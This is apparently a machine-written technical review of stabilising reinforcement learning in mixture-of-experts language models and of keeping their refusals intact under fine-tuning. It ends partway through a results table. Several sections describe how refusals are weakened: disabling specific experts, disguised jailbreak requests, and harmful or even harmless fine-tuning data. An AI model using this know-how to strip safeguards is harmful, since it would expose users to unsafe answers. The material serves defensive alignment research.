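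Small changes in an answer's ratio matter in GSPO because its clipping range is very narrow. Zheng and colleagues set it from 0.9997 to 1.0004, so a good 500-token answer with a ratio of 1.002 contributes nothing to the update. A large swing in one token's ratio can therefore cause an answer to be clipped unless the answer is long or other tokens offset the swing. If token ratios vary independently around 1 by about 5%, the answer's ratio typically differs from 1 by 0.0005 for 10,000 tokens, 0.002 for 500 tokens and 0.007 for 50 tokens. Refusals are often short, so a range tuned on long reasoning answers could discard many of them. An alignment team should log the share of clipped answers by length and widen the range if most short answers are clipped.

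The opposite mistake is to keep GRPO's clipping range in GSPO. With an upper limit of 1.2, the average token would have to become 20% more likely before GSPO clipped anything. *What Broke & Why* warns that this error can ruin a run without any obvious sign.

Zheng and colleagues used GSPO to train a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four updates per batch, and tested it on mathematics and programming. GSPO training stayed stable without replay. For the same amount of computation, GSPO scored higher than GRPO with replay, although the paper shows the scores only as curves. GSPO also learned faster than GRPO, even though the share of tokens it clipped was about 100 times as large. Alibaba has since used GSPO to train Qwen3 models.

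The clipping probably matters more than using the ratio $s$ as a weight. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B that removed $s$ as a weight but kept the clipping of whole answers. The learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped. This makes sense, because multiplying an update by a number like 1.0004 hardly changes it.

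GSPO does not guarantee stability. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, it collapsed from one of the two fine-tuned starting models.

### R2: replaying the old experts

Before GSPO, the Qwen team stabilised GRPO with what it now calls vanilla routing replay, or R2. When the training program computes the old probabilities, it records which experts the old weights choose. It then forces those choices in every update on the batch:

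$$u_t^{\text{R2}} = \frac{\pi(y_t;\theta,R^{\pi}_{\text{old}})}{\pi(y_t;\theta_{\text{old}},R^{\pi}_{\text{old}})}$$

Both probabilities are now computed with the same experts, so the ratio reflects only changes in the weights. In the four-expert example from the first section, an update that moved expert 3 ahead of expert 2 cut the layer's output from 1.38 to 0.22. With R2, the layer still runs experts 1 and 2, and its output stays at 1.38. However, this token does not train expert 3, although the updated router would choose it.

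Unlike R3, R2 does not affect $c_t$, but it needs no changes to the generating program. R2 makes no difference to the first update from each batch, because the weights have not changed yet and the router would choose the recorded experts anyway.

In the GSPO paper's tests, GRPO converged normally only with R2. In *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 385-million-parameter MoE model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They tried freezing the router, copying the old router scores and replaying the old experts, but none of these stabilised training satisfactorily. Their model sent each token to only one expert per layer, so a change of expert replaced the entire MoE output. The results may therefore not apply to models that use eight experts per token.

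### The Qwen team's comparison of no replay, R2 and R3

The most direct evidence on when to use replay comes from the Qwen team's later paper, which split the importance ratio in two. Zheng and colleagues trained a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 4,096 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each update used 1,024 answers, and they generated between 1,024 and 8,192 answers at a time to vary the number of updates per batch from one to eight. They deliberately made the test hard by generating answers in 8-bit arithmetic and training in 16-bit.

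Their baseline was a plain policy gradient that weights each token by its importance ratio, capped at 5, and clips tokens whose $u_t$ falls outside 0.8 to 1.27. The table gives the outcomes on 90 competition problems. The paper plots the scores but does not list final values. The dash marks a combination whose outcome the paper does not describe.

| Updates per batch | No replay | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
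| 1 | Stable, best score | Identical to no replay | No gain |
| 2 | Early collapse | Best | Worse than R2 |
| 4 | Early collapse | Unstable, worse than R3 | Best |
| 8 | – | Unstable, worse than R3 | Best |

With one update per batch, the simple importance correction was the most stable method. Training with R3 but without that correction collapsed quickly, although Ma and colleagues had found R3 stable on its own. Zheng and colleagues suggest that those earlier runs, which lasted at most 180 steps and used 16-bit generation, were too short and too easy to expose the problem. Dividing each answer's loss by its length, as GRPO does, kept training stable but lowered the score.

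With two or four updates, clipping and replay were both necessary. Runs with R2 but no clipping collapsed early, as did runs with clipping but no replay.

Zheng and colleagues explain the change from R2 to R3 as a trade-off between more reliable ratios and the bias from training with forced experts. R2 avoids that bias in the first update from each batch, which covers half the answers when there are two updates and an eighth when there are eight. With few updates, the extra bias from R3 may outweigh the gain in reliability. This hypothesis fits the scores, but the experiments did not isolate the cause.

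Once training was stable, runs with one update per batch and runs with several reached similar peak scores. Several updates make training faster, but this matters less for safety training if most answers are short refusals that are quick to generate. An alignment team can often avoid the problem by making one update per batch.

In a separate test with R2 and two updates per batch, Zheng and colleagues started from three versions of a small Qwen3Next MoE model, each fine-tuned on answers from a different larger model. Long RL training brought all three to similar scores in mathematics. This result does not show whether differences in their refusals would also disappear, because the rewards did not cover refusals.

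### RSPO: smaller updates where routing has shifted

Zhang and colleagues proposed router-shift policy optimisation (RSPO) as an alternative to fixing the experts. For each token, RSPO looks up the $k$ experts that the old weights chose and compares the router's old and new probabilities for them. With $p_i^{(l)}$ for the probability of expert $i$ in layer $l$, and $L$ MoE layers, the weight is

$$\gamma_t = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in T_{\text{old}}^{(l)}}\left|\log p_{i,\text{new}}^{(l)}-\log p_{i,\text{old}}^{(l)}\right|\right)$$

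The weight $\gamma_t$ is 1 if nothing has changed. It is 0.83 if the probability of every old expert has risen by 20%, and 0.92 if the probability of one expert in eight has halved in every layer. A floor limits how far the weight can fall. Floors of 0.5 and 0.8 worked about equally well, but a floor of 0.2 suppressed too much of the learning signal.

In RSPO's printed objective, a low $\gamma_t$ scales the update for the whole answer, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as reducing the weight of single tokens. The objective multiplies each token's clipped ratio by its weight and takes the geometric mean over all tokens, as in GSPO's ratio. In a 500-token answer, one token with a weight of 0.5 changes the scale of the update by only 0.14%, so RSPO can react to drift across an answer but hardly to drift in a few of its tokens.

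The program must also treat $\gamma_t$ as a constant. When Zhang and colleagues let gradients flow through it on their small model, training collapsed after about 40 steps.

The RSPO experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 40,000 mathematics problems and two updates per batch. One of the baselines, GMPO, uses a geometric mean as GSPO does, but clips individual tokens.

| Method | Average score on five mathematics tests |
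|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.2 |
| GRPO | 71.5 |
| GSPO | 76.4 |
| GMPO | 76.4 |
| RSPO | 77.1 |

GRPO's validation score fell sharply between steps 200 and 500 and ended below the starting model's. The other three methods stayed stable. RSPO's lead of 0.7 points is too small to show that its drift weight helps, since GSPO and GMPO achieved most of the improvement without it. However, adding the weight to GRPO or GSPO made training steadier on the small model.

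In the version published in July 2026, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) add programming tasks. They also report that the importance ratios became more volatile and clipping came in bursts before each collapse, which is a useful warning sign. Logging the clipped share at every update, not just its average over many updates, makes such bursts visible.

### PR²: predicting the next choice of experts

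R2's record becomes outdated as the router changes. Predictive routing replay (PR²), which Dong and colleagues propose, tries to record the experts that the router will prefer after the next few updates. It adds a small predictor to each router. When the old model processes a token with hidden state $h$ and router scores $s_{\text{old}}$, the predictor adds a bias $hW_p$:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(s_{\text{old}} + hW_p)$$

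The $k$ experts with the highest $\hat{p}$ process the token, and the program records them. During the updates, the program replays these experts with the predictor switched off, so the current router still sets their weights. From the second update on, it also trains the predictor to reduce the KL divergence between $p$, the current router's probabilities, and $\hat{p}$. This loss changes only $W_p$, and the updated predictor takes effect with the next batch.

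In the four-expert example, experts 2 and 3 had scores of 1.50 and 1.45. If training has been moving similar tokens towards expert 3, the predictor might add 0.08 to expert 3's score, raising it to 1.53. PR² would then record experts 1 and 3, so expert 3 would start to learn from the token before the router's own scores ranked it above expert 2.

A low prediction error does not guarantee the right experts. Dong and colleagues prove that the predicted and current sets match if

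$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat{p}) < \frac{\Delta^2}{2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the router's $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th highest probabilities. With a gap of 0.02, the divergence must stay below 0.0002. The guarantee is therefore weakest for near-ties, where expert changes are most likely.

Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics. The table shows average scores on four competition tests.

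| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | GRPO with R2 | GRPO with PR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 46.8 |
| 4 | 30.6 | 36.5 | 33.2 | 46.2 |
| 8 | 30.3 | 33.2 | 33.7 | 41.9 |

With two updates per batch, plain GRPO had spikes in its loss and sudden drops in reward. R2 removed the worst spikes, but clipping and entropy still oscillated late in training. PR² gave smoother curves. At the end, the recorded and current sets of experts matched exactly in 91.5% of cases with PR² and 88.8% with R2.

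An improvement of 8 to 13 points over R2 is surprisingly large for a rise of less than three percentage points in exact matches. A second experiment, averaged over three random seeds, tested PR³, which adds the same prediction to R3. Scores rose from 42.1 to 44.7 with two updates, from 42.7 to 46.0 with four and from 37.8 to 40.0 with eight. These smaller gains of two to three points are probably a better guide to what prediction adds.

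R3 also scored 4.6 points higher than R2 with two updates per batch, although the two results come from separate tables. This conflicts with the Qwen team's finding that R2 is better in that setting.

PR² also had the best average in every setting on two other models, Moonlight-16B-A3B and OLMoE. On OLMoE, all methods were within two points of each other. On Moonlight with four updates, GRPO averaged 49.3, R2 61.5 and PR² 62.6. Fixing Moonlight's experts during the updates helped a great deal, even though it had the smallest mismatch between programs of any model Ma and colleagues measured. Router drift can therefore matter even when the mismatch between programs is small.

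The predictors for Qwen3-30B-A3B have 12.6 million parameters, as many as the routers, and add less than 1% to the computation in the active experts. Memory is a larger burden than computation because, to train the predictors, PR² stores hidden states and router scores for 2,048 tokens of each long answer. This takes 453 MB per answer, or about 232 GB across all machines for the batches of 512 answers used in these runs.

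### Router Drift Control: dropping answers whose routing has moved

Jin and colleagues leave the current router free to choose and discard the answers whose routing has changed most. For each layer, Router Drift Control (RDC) calculates the share of an answer's expert choices that went to each expert. Let $f_i^{\text{gen}}$ be expert $i$'s share when the generating program wrote the answer, and $f_i^{\text{train}}$ its share under the model in training. The drift score is

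$$D = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left|f_{i,l}^{\text{gen}}-f_{i,l}^{\text{train}}\right|$$

If 5% of an answer's choices move from expert 2 to expert 3 in every layer, $D$ is 0.05. Before each update, RDC groups answers of similar length and drops the 8% of each group with the highest scores. It then applies TIS, the capped correction for $c_t$, to the rest. The score measures change from the generating program's choices, so it includes both the mismatch between programs and the drift from updates.

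The score can miss changes that cancel out. If one token moves from expert 2 to expert 3 and another moves from 3 to 2, the shares stay the same and $D$ is zero. A token-by-token overlap would detect both changes.

Jin and colleagues prefer filtering because of their objection, mentioned earlier, that replay drops part of the learning signal. They define the resulting bias in the gradient as

$$b = \nabla J_{\text{replay}} - \nabla J_{\text{natural}}$$

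where the two objectives differ only in the choice of experts. Their proof shows that $b$ can be non-zero but not how large it is in practice. Nor is the natural gradient a perfect standard, since it may rest on badly distorted importance ratios. Whether replay's bias is worse than this distortion is an empirical question. Filtering has a bias of its own, because the dropped answers may differ systematically from the others.

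The experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained on mathematics with 2,048 answers per batch. The averages below are of the best scores on one logic test and three mathematics tests, with the best score for each test taken separately during training.

| Setting | GRPO | GRPO with R3 | GRPO with TIS | GRPO with TIS and RDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 update per batch | 75.2 | 75.2 | 78.9 | 80.7 |
| 4 updates per batch | 63.8 | 69.9 | 72.3 | 74.9 |
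| 16 updates per batch | 61.7 | 64.5 | 77.3 | 82.0 |
| Asynchronous | 64.3 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 70.3 |

RDC improved on TIS in every setting, with the largest gain at 16 updates. In the asynchronous runs, GRPO collapsed after about 100 steps, and its answers shrank from around 6,000 tokens to 2,000. R3 prevented the collapse, but its accuracy declined late in training, while TIS with RDC stayed stable.

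These results seem to contradict the Qwen team's, in which runs with importance correction but no replay collapsed at four updates. One reason may be that Jin and colleagues report the best score during training, which can hide a later decline. They also tested R3 without TIS, while the Qwen team combined the two. RDC has therefore not been compared with its strongest competitor, R3 with TIS. It has also not been compared with R2 or PR².

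### Rewards for mathematics are not rewards for safety

Nearly all these comparisons use rewards for correct answers to mathematics, logic or programming problems. Safety training usually relies on a reward model or a judge, whose scores are less reliable than a check against a known answer. The closest example outside those fields is *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which uses GSPO to train agents for peer review and rebuttal. It shows that GSPO can work with other kinds of reward, but not that it works better than replay or filtering. *MESA* used GRPO for safety training on MoE models, but as a baseline for its own method, not to test these remedies.

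Safety training could also change the ranking because part of what the model learns may be to send harmful requests to different experts. RSPO gives less weight to answers whose routing has shifted, and RDC discards those that have shifted most, so both could weaken the effect of the examples that are changing the model's behaviour. Replay would train the experts in the old route on those examples, but not the experts in the new one. A developer can check for this by logging how many harmful and harmless requests each method drops or scales down, and by testing refusals with natural routing after training.

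### Choosing a remedy

The table assumes the developer has measured how often the generating and training programs choose different experts. When both programs choose the same experts, R2 and R3 replay the same choices, and R2 is the simpler option.

| How the team uses its answers | Do the two programs choose different experts? | Remedy the evidence favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
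| One update per batch | Rarely | No routing remedy | Follows from the formulas, since both ratio factors stay close to 1 |
| One update per batch | Often | TIS; add R3 if the mismatch keeps growing | Zheng and colleagues and Jin and colleagues support TIS alone; one of Ma and colleagues' runs collapsed with it |
| Two updates per batch | Rarely | R2 with clipping, or GSPO | Indirect, because the main comparison used programs that disagreed |
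| Two updates per batch | Often | R2 with clipping and TIS | Direct in the Qwen team's comparison, but R3 scored higher in the tests by Dong and colleagues |
| Four or more updates per batch | Rarely | R2 with clipping, or GSPO | Mixed; each scored higher than the other in some of the tests by Dong and colleagues |
| Four or more updates per batch | Often | R3 with clipping and TIS | Direct in the Qwen team's comparison; RDC with TIS is a promising alternative |
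| Asynchronous training | Often | TIS with RDC | One study, which did not test R3 and TIS together |

PR² and PR³ are worth trying when a team already uses replay and needs many updates per batch. They had the best average scores in their developers' tests, but those tests all come from one research group.

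## Finding where refusals sit in the model

A model could refuse harmful requests in two ways. Its router could send them to particular experts that have learned to decline, in which case a developer has to preserve that routing. Or the router could send each request to the usual experts for its topic, such as chemistry, and those experts could have learned to decline the harmful ones. Fine-tuning could then weaken refusals by changing what the experts compute, even if the routing stays the same. A model can also combine the two, and its attention layers may contribute.

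### Two meanings of "safety-critical expert"

Researchers use "safety-critical expert" in two senses. *SAFEx* (2025) and Kim and colleagues use it for refusal experts, which are active on harmful requests and which the model's refusals depend on. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who introduce a method called RASA in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, use it for jailbreak-activated experts. The model uses these experts more when a disguised harmful request succeeds than when it refuses the undisguised version.

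Both searches start by counting how often each expert runs on different sets of requests. For jailbreak-activated experts, Liang and colleagues pair each plain request with a disguised version, and keep the pair only if the model refuses the first and answers the second. Each expert's score is the difference between its two frequencies:

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{disguised}} - f_i^{\text{plain}}$$

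The table shows an invented layer in which the router picks two of five experts for each token, so each column adds up to 200%.

| Expert | Harmless requests | Plain harmful requests, refused | Disguised harmful requests, answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 55% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 15% | 55% |
| D | 70% | 35% | 35% |
| E | 40% | 40% | 45% |

Expert B is a candidate refusal expert because it receives many tokens only when the model refuses. Expert C is jailbreak-activated, with a score of +40 points, while B's score is −40. Candidate refusal experts and jailbreak-activated experts tend to be different experts because every token gets the same number of experts, so when a disguise draws tokens away from some experts, others must receive more.

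Expert A runs more often than any other expert on plain harmful requests, but it runs just as often on harmless ones. Kim and colleagues treat the top-ranked experts on harmful requests as safety-critical, so their selection can include general-purpose experts like A.

Confusing the two meanings could lead to the wrong training decision. A developer would want to protect B during later fine-tuning but correct C, which helped produce the harmful answers. RASA selects experts to correct them, so freezing those experts would prevent the correction.

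### How far refusals depend on a few experts

*SAFEx*, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, looks for refusal experts. Frequencies vary with the requests in a sample, so it draws several samples and keeps only the experts that rank near the top in all of them. It then divides these experts into two groups:

- The harmful content detection group ranks near the top on both plain and disguised harmful requests.
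- The harmful response control group ranks near the top on plain harmful requests only.

If the cut-off in the invented layer is the top two, expert A is in the detection group and expert B is in the control group.

To check the detection group, *SAFEx* trained simple classifiers on the outputs of the group's experts. These classifiers distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones better than classifiers trained on the outputs of randomly chosen neighbouring experts. The group's outputs therefore contain information about harmfulness, but the model may not use it to refuse.

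The evidence for the control group is more direct. *SAFEx* disabled the experts in this group in four models and measured the share of harmful requests each model still refused. The last column shows the refusal rate on jailbreaks with all experts working.

| Model | Experts disabled | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
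| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 47.0% |

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, disabling 0.2% of the experts lowered the refusal rate by 22 percentage points. That is a large effect for so few experts, but about three quarters of the refusals remained in every model. Either most refusals did not depend on these experts, or the other experts could make up for their loss.

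The *SAFEx* preprint does not report results for disabling the same number of random experts. The closest thing to a control is a run on Qwen3-30B-A3B with 15 experts chosen without the repeated sampling. Disabling them lowered refusals by only 7 points, so the effect does not come from disabling just any frequently used experts.

A more serious weakness is that the definition of the control group doesn't compare harmful requests with harmless ones. *SAFEx* found that expert use on harmless requests resembled use on plain harmful ones. Some "control" experts may therefore be general-purpose experts for plainly worded text. Disabling them could make the model less coherent, which would also lower the refusal rate.

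*SAFEx* also argues that reliance on a few experts makes MoE models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Jailbreaks lowered refusals by 48.4 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 27.8 points in Qwen3-32B, a dense model from the same family. However, the dense model uses about ten times as many parameters per token, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture.

### Does the router decide, or what the experts have learned?

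Kim and colleagues take results like these as evidence that refusals depend on routing harmful requests to the right experts. But disabling an expert only tests whether refusals need its computation. An expert that handles all chemistry questions could be essential for refusing the dangerous ones, even if the model routes them the same way as harmless ones.

*RASET* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) found that routing varies far more with a request's topic than with whether the model refuses. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang et al., 2026) reports similar results in more detail, but the two papers share several authors, so this is not independent confirmation. *RARE* measured how much the router's probabilities differed between texts using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.

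In three models, routing was more similar between a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request than between refusals of two different requests. Changing requests so that the model would refuse them produced a routing divergence of only 0.035 for coding and 0.010 for translation. Switching between coding and translation changed routing much more, whether or not the model refused.

The comparison most relevant to harmful intent paired harmful and harmless requests with the same topic and structure. These pairs had a divergence of 0.10, compared with 0.23 to 0.24 for random pairs. So topic matters more, but the matched pairs still diverged over two fifths as much as the random ones. Some of this divergence may reflect harmful intent, and some may come from the words changed to make a request harmless.

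These averages are consistent with *SAFEx*. In a model with 6,144 experts, using 12 of them more or less often may hardly change the average, even if refusals depend heavily on those 12. The model may also already use those experts for the topic, in which case it could refuse without any change in routing.

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested more directly whether routing frequencies show where refusals arise. For each expert in gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral-8x7B and OLMoE, they compared how much its routing differed between harmful and harmless requests with how much its output influenced refusals. The correlation was weak and inconsistent, ranging from −0.35 to 0.32 across models and system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's request). Only in gpt-oss-20b were experts with large routing differences more influential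 than randomly chosen ones.

One reason may be that Marbut and colleagues counted only the top-ranked expert for each token. In gpt-oss-20b, that expert's weight is on average 1.1 times that of the fourth-ranked one, so all four contribute almost equally. When they counted all four, the entropy of expert use rose by 38%, and much of the apparent concentration in a few "safety experts" disappeared. They also suggest that routing differences may identify experts that detect harm instead of those that produce the refusal.

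The study found that a single expert's output could strongly influence refusals, averaging 78% of the effect of a whole layer's output. However, the most influential experts were often not in the most influential layer. In that layer, the most influential expert had 54% of the whole layer's effect, and all the layer's experts together had 61%. The rest came through attention or from earlier layers.

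System prompts made the experts less important. In the most influential layer, the experts accounted for an average of 76% of the effect without a system prompt, but under half with a safety-related one. Attention may contribute more when the model refuses because of an instruction in the prompt. Developers should therefore examine refusals both with and without their product's system prompt.

The evidence suggests that the refusal signal is spread over attention and the experts that usually handle the topic, though some of these experts matter more than others. A small, dedicated set of experts is unlikely to handle refusals alone. Liang and colleagues' causal tests suggest that safety fine-tuning of all parameters can make refusals depend on routing, so results from the starting model may not hold for the fine-tuned one.

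### Early layers or upper layers?

Kim and colleagues found the largest routing changes in OLMoE's upper layers, while Liang and colleagues found most of their selected experts in its first four layers. The two studies measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

| | Kim and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compare | The aligned model and a fine-tuned version of it | Plain and disguised requests in the same model |
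| Requests | Plain harmful requests, measured at the last token | Refused requests and successful jailbreaks with the same aim |
| Where the result is concentrated | Upper layers | Layers 0 to 3 of 16 |
| What it can locate | Where fine-tuning changes routing most | Where a disguise changes expert use most |

Kim and colleagues measured safety routing drift, the divergence between the two models' routing of harmful requests. Drift was largest in the upper layers, and they suggest this is because models usually distinguish harmful features only after the middle layers. A simpler possibility is that changes in the hidden state accumulated from layer to layer, since their LoRA matrices were on the attention projections of every layer. Drift would then grow with depth even if refusals did not arise in the upper layers.

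Constraining the routing in layers 8 to 15 protected refusals almost as well as constraining all 16 layers. This is better evidence that the upper layers matter, but it does not show that refusals depend only on them, because training can keep a router's scores in layer 12, for example, unchanged by adjusting the attention weights in any earlier layer.

Liang and colleagues picked the 128 experts with the highest $\Delta_i$ in each training batch. Between 86% and 96% of these experts were in layers 0 to 3, depending on the type of jailbreak, and none were above layer 5. When they averaged $\Delta_i$ over all batches first, the top 128 were spread across all 16 layers, with 4 to 12 in each.

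Their explanation is that early-layer scores vary more from batch to batch. An early-layer expert might score +30 points in one batch and −25 in the next, while an upper-layer expert scores +5 in both. The early-layer expert would be selected in the first batch, although its average across the two is only 2.5. The explanation is plausible because a disguise changes the words, and the first layers are closest to them.

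Over a whole run, the batches for each type of jailbreak together selected 234 to 265 different experts, including at least 200 of the 256 in the first four layers. The paper is also inconsistent about the selection rule. Its training settings describe choosing the top 10% to 15% of experts in each layer, which would spread them over the whole model. The concentration in early layers is therefore weak evidence about where jailbreaks take effect.

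The same problem affects the finding that different jailbreaks activate many of the same experts. For pairs of jailbreak types, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either set was 0.31 to 0.38, compared with 0.07 for sets chosen at random from the whole model. But two random sets of 128 experts from the first four layers would have a ratio of about 0.33. If the jailbreak sets came mostly from those layers, that alone could explain the overlap.

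### What to measure on a new model

Neither layer result can be assumed to hold for a model with a different depth or number of experts, so developers should measure their own model. They can test with the texts already used to log routing during training, if the harmless requests match the harmful ones in topic and wording and they add disguised versions of the harmful ones. For each layer, they should record all $k$ selected experts and their weights, both at the end of the request and during the first words of the answer. Repeating the measurements on several samples shows which differences are stable, and comparing requests on different topics shows whether harmfulness changes routing more than an ordinary change of subject does.

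These counts can suggest which experts might cause refusals, but they cannot prove that any of them does. A frequently used expert may contribute little to the decision, or other experts may be able to replace it. A rarely used expert may be decisive if it runs on the first word of the answer, which is only 0.5% of the tokens in a 200-token exchange. Counts are also uninformative for shared experts, which always run, although Meng and colleagues train refusals through them.

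To show that part of a model helps cause refusals, a developer has to change that part while holding the rest fixed. The developer should also make the same change to experts in the same layers that process about as many tokens, and check that the model still answers harmless requests coherently. Without these controls, general damage to the model can be mistaken for a loss of refusals.

The most useful test for a developer who mainly wants to preserve refusals is to run a short trial of the planned fine-tuning and then restore the original routing. Suppose the original model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests and the fine-tuned one refuses 60. If sending each token to the experts the original model chose raises this to 90, the change in routing explains most of the loss, and the developer should constrain routing during the full run. If the figure stays near 60, the cause is probably a change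 in the weights of the experts or the attention layers. The developer can restore the original weights of each in turn to find out which to protect.

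## Keeping refusals intact while fine-tuning for another task

Fine-tuning an aligned model to summarise conversations or write database queries can weaken its refusals, even if the company doing it doesn't intend to change them. In an early demonstration in 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, on ten harmful examples. This cost less than $0.20 and compromised the model's safeguards, according to slides by Park, Chauhan and Liu. Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless instruction data such as Alpaca could weaken refusals, according to *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*.

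Accuracy on the new task is a poor indicator of whether a model has lost its refusals. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports tests on the dense model Llama2-7B in which unsafe answers became more frequent as the share of harmful training examples rose, but accuracy on the intended task barely changed. Even small shares can be harmful. In *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), ordinary SFT on Alpaca data led to high rates of unsafe answers at every harmful share tested, from 1% to 9%.

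Harmless data can do nearly as much damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained aligned models on 100 harmless examples, and the harmfulness score rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%. This score is the percentage of harmful test requests that receive an unsafe answer. Randomly chosen examples did about as much harm as examples selected for their conflict with safety training, so a few bad examples in the data cannot fully explain the effect. "Routing" in the paper's title refers to how the last layers turn an internal recognition of harm into a refusal, not to expert routing.

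That last step seems to be the fragile part. Guo and colleagues found that, after the 100 examples, the sensitivity of refusals to small changes in the output matrix of the last feed-forward network had risen 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. The internal signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but a signal for complying now outweighed it. This would explain why a few safety examples could restore refusals, and why starting the answer with refusal-style words could halve the harmfulness score without any training. LoRA reduced the early loss of refusals but protected them less as the training set grew.

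A narrow dataset may be riskier than a varied one. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples that were similar to one another raised the harmfulness score of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0% to 56%, while 100 explicitly harmful examples raised it to 75%. Many business datasets are just as uniform, with the same kind of request and the same answer format in every example.

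None of these explanations involves a router. In an MoE model, fine-tuning can also cause refusals to fail by changing which experts process harmful requests.

### Measuring safety routing drift

Kim and colleagues measure safety routing drift as a KL divergence between router probabilities. With $r(x\mid w)$ for the router's scores on request $x$ under weights $w$, the drift in one layer is

$$d(w_{\text{ft}}, x) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\text{softmax}(r(x\mid w_{\text{align}}))\;\|\;\text{softmax}(r(x\mid w_{\text{ft}}))\bigr)$$

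where $w_{\text{align}}$ are the weights of the aligned starting model and $w_{\text{ft}}$ those of the fine-tuned one. They measure it at the last token of the request, just before the answer begins.

Drift doesn't measure how many experts changed, so logging it is no substitute for logging the overlap between the old and new experts. In the four-expert example from the first section, the scores were 2.0, 1.5, 1.45 and 0.1. Raising the third score to 1.55 replaced expert 2 with expert 3, but the drift is only about 0.001. If the first score rises to 3.0 instead, experts 1 and 2 both stay selected, but the drift is 0.12, over a hundred times as large.

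Besides the harmless Alpaca run described in the first section, Kim and colleagues trained the same three models, OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on 5,000 dialogue summaries from the SAMSum dataset and 500 harmful examples, so about 9% of the data was harmful. Drift and harmfulness both rose much further than in the Alpaca run, and the two were strongly correlated in every model. The p-values were far below 0.05, but they overstate the evidence because successive checkpoints of one run are not independent observations.

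### How SafeMoE limits the drift

Kim and colleagues' remedy, *SafeMoE*, appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. It adds a penalty on drift to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$L_{\text{reg}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{l}\; D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\text{softmax}(r^{(l)}(x\mid w_{\text{align}})/\tau)\;\|\;\text{softmax}(r^{(l)}(x\mid w)/\tau)\bigr)$$

The averages run over a set of harmful requests $x$ and all MoE layers $l$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the penalty concentrates on the top-ranked experts. In the four-expert example, the original probabilities are 0.43, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.06 at $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 0.5$ they become 0.58, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.01, so the lowest-ranked expert hardly affects the penalty. Smaller values of $\tau$ protected refusals better. Kim and colleagues used the smallest value between 0.1 and 1.3 that kept the loss in task accuracy within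 1%.

Computing the penalty at every step would be expensive, so the algorithm alternates between the two objectives:

1. Before training, it runs 100 harmful requests through the aligned model and stores the router scores.
2. It trains on the task data as usual.
3. Once per epoch, it goes through the 100 requests in batches and updates the weights to reduce the penalty.
4. It then returns to the task data with the corrected weights.

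The harmful requests don't need answers, because the training target is the original model's routing. The stored scores take little space. OLMoE has 16 layers with 64 experts each, so 100 requests produce 102,400 scores, and Kimi K3 would produce about 8 million for the same requests.

SafeMoE also adds little computation. A three-epoch run on 5,500 examples processes 16,500 examples, and SafeMoE adds 300 short requests, or 1.8%. On OLMoE, measured training time rose by 2.1% with LoRA and by about the same with full fine-tuning.

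The corrections come only once per epoch, so refusals could weaken again between them. In the OLMoE run, the first correction came after about 150 steps, and at the checkpoints after it, harmfulness stayed well below that of ordinary fine-tuning. Still, a team that stops training between corrections should apply the penalty once more and test the resulting model.

### Results on eight models

Kim and colleagues compared SafeMoE with four methods developed for dense models. SafeInstr mixes safe examples into the training data, and SaLoRA initialises the LoRA matrices with values optimised on safe examples. The other two methods are applied after fine-tuning. Antidote removes parameters that contribute to harmful answers, and SafeDelta keeps only the weight changes that help the task without reducing safety too much.

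The table gives harmfulness scores on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. Another model, Llama Guard 4, judged the answers. In each pair, the first number is for training on dialogue summaries and the second is for training on database queries. Both training sets included the 500 harmful examples.

| Method | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Extra time on OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
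| Before fine-tuning | 0 / 0 | 3 / 3 | 0 / 0 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62 / 64 | 49 / 37 | 70 / 72 | – |
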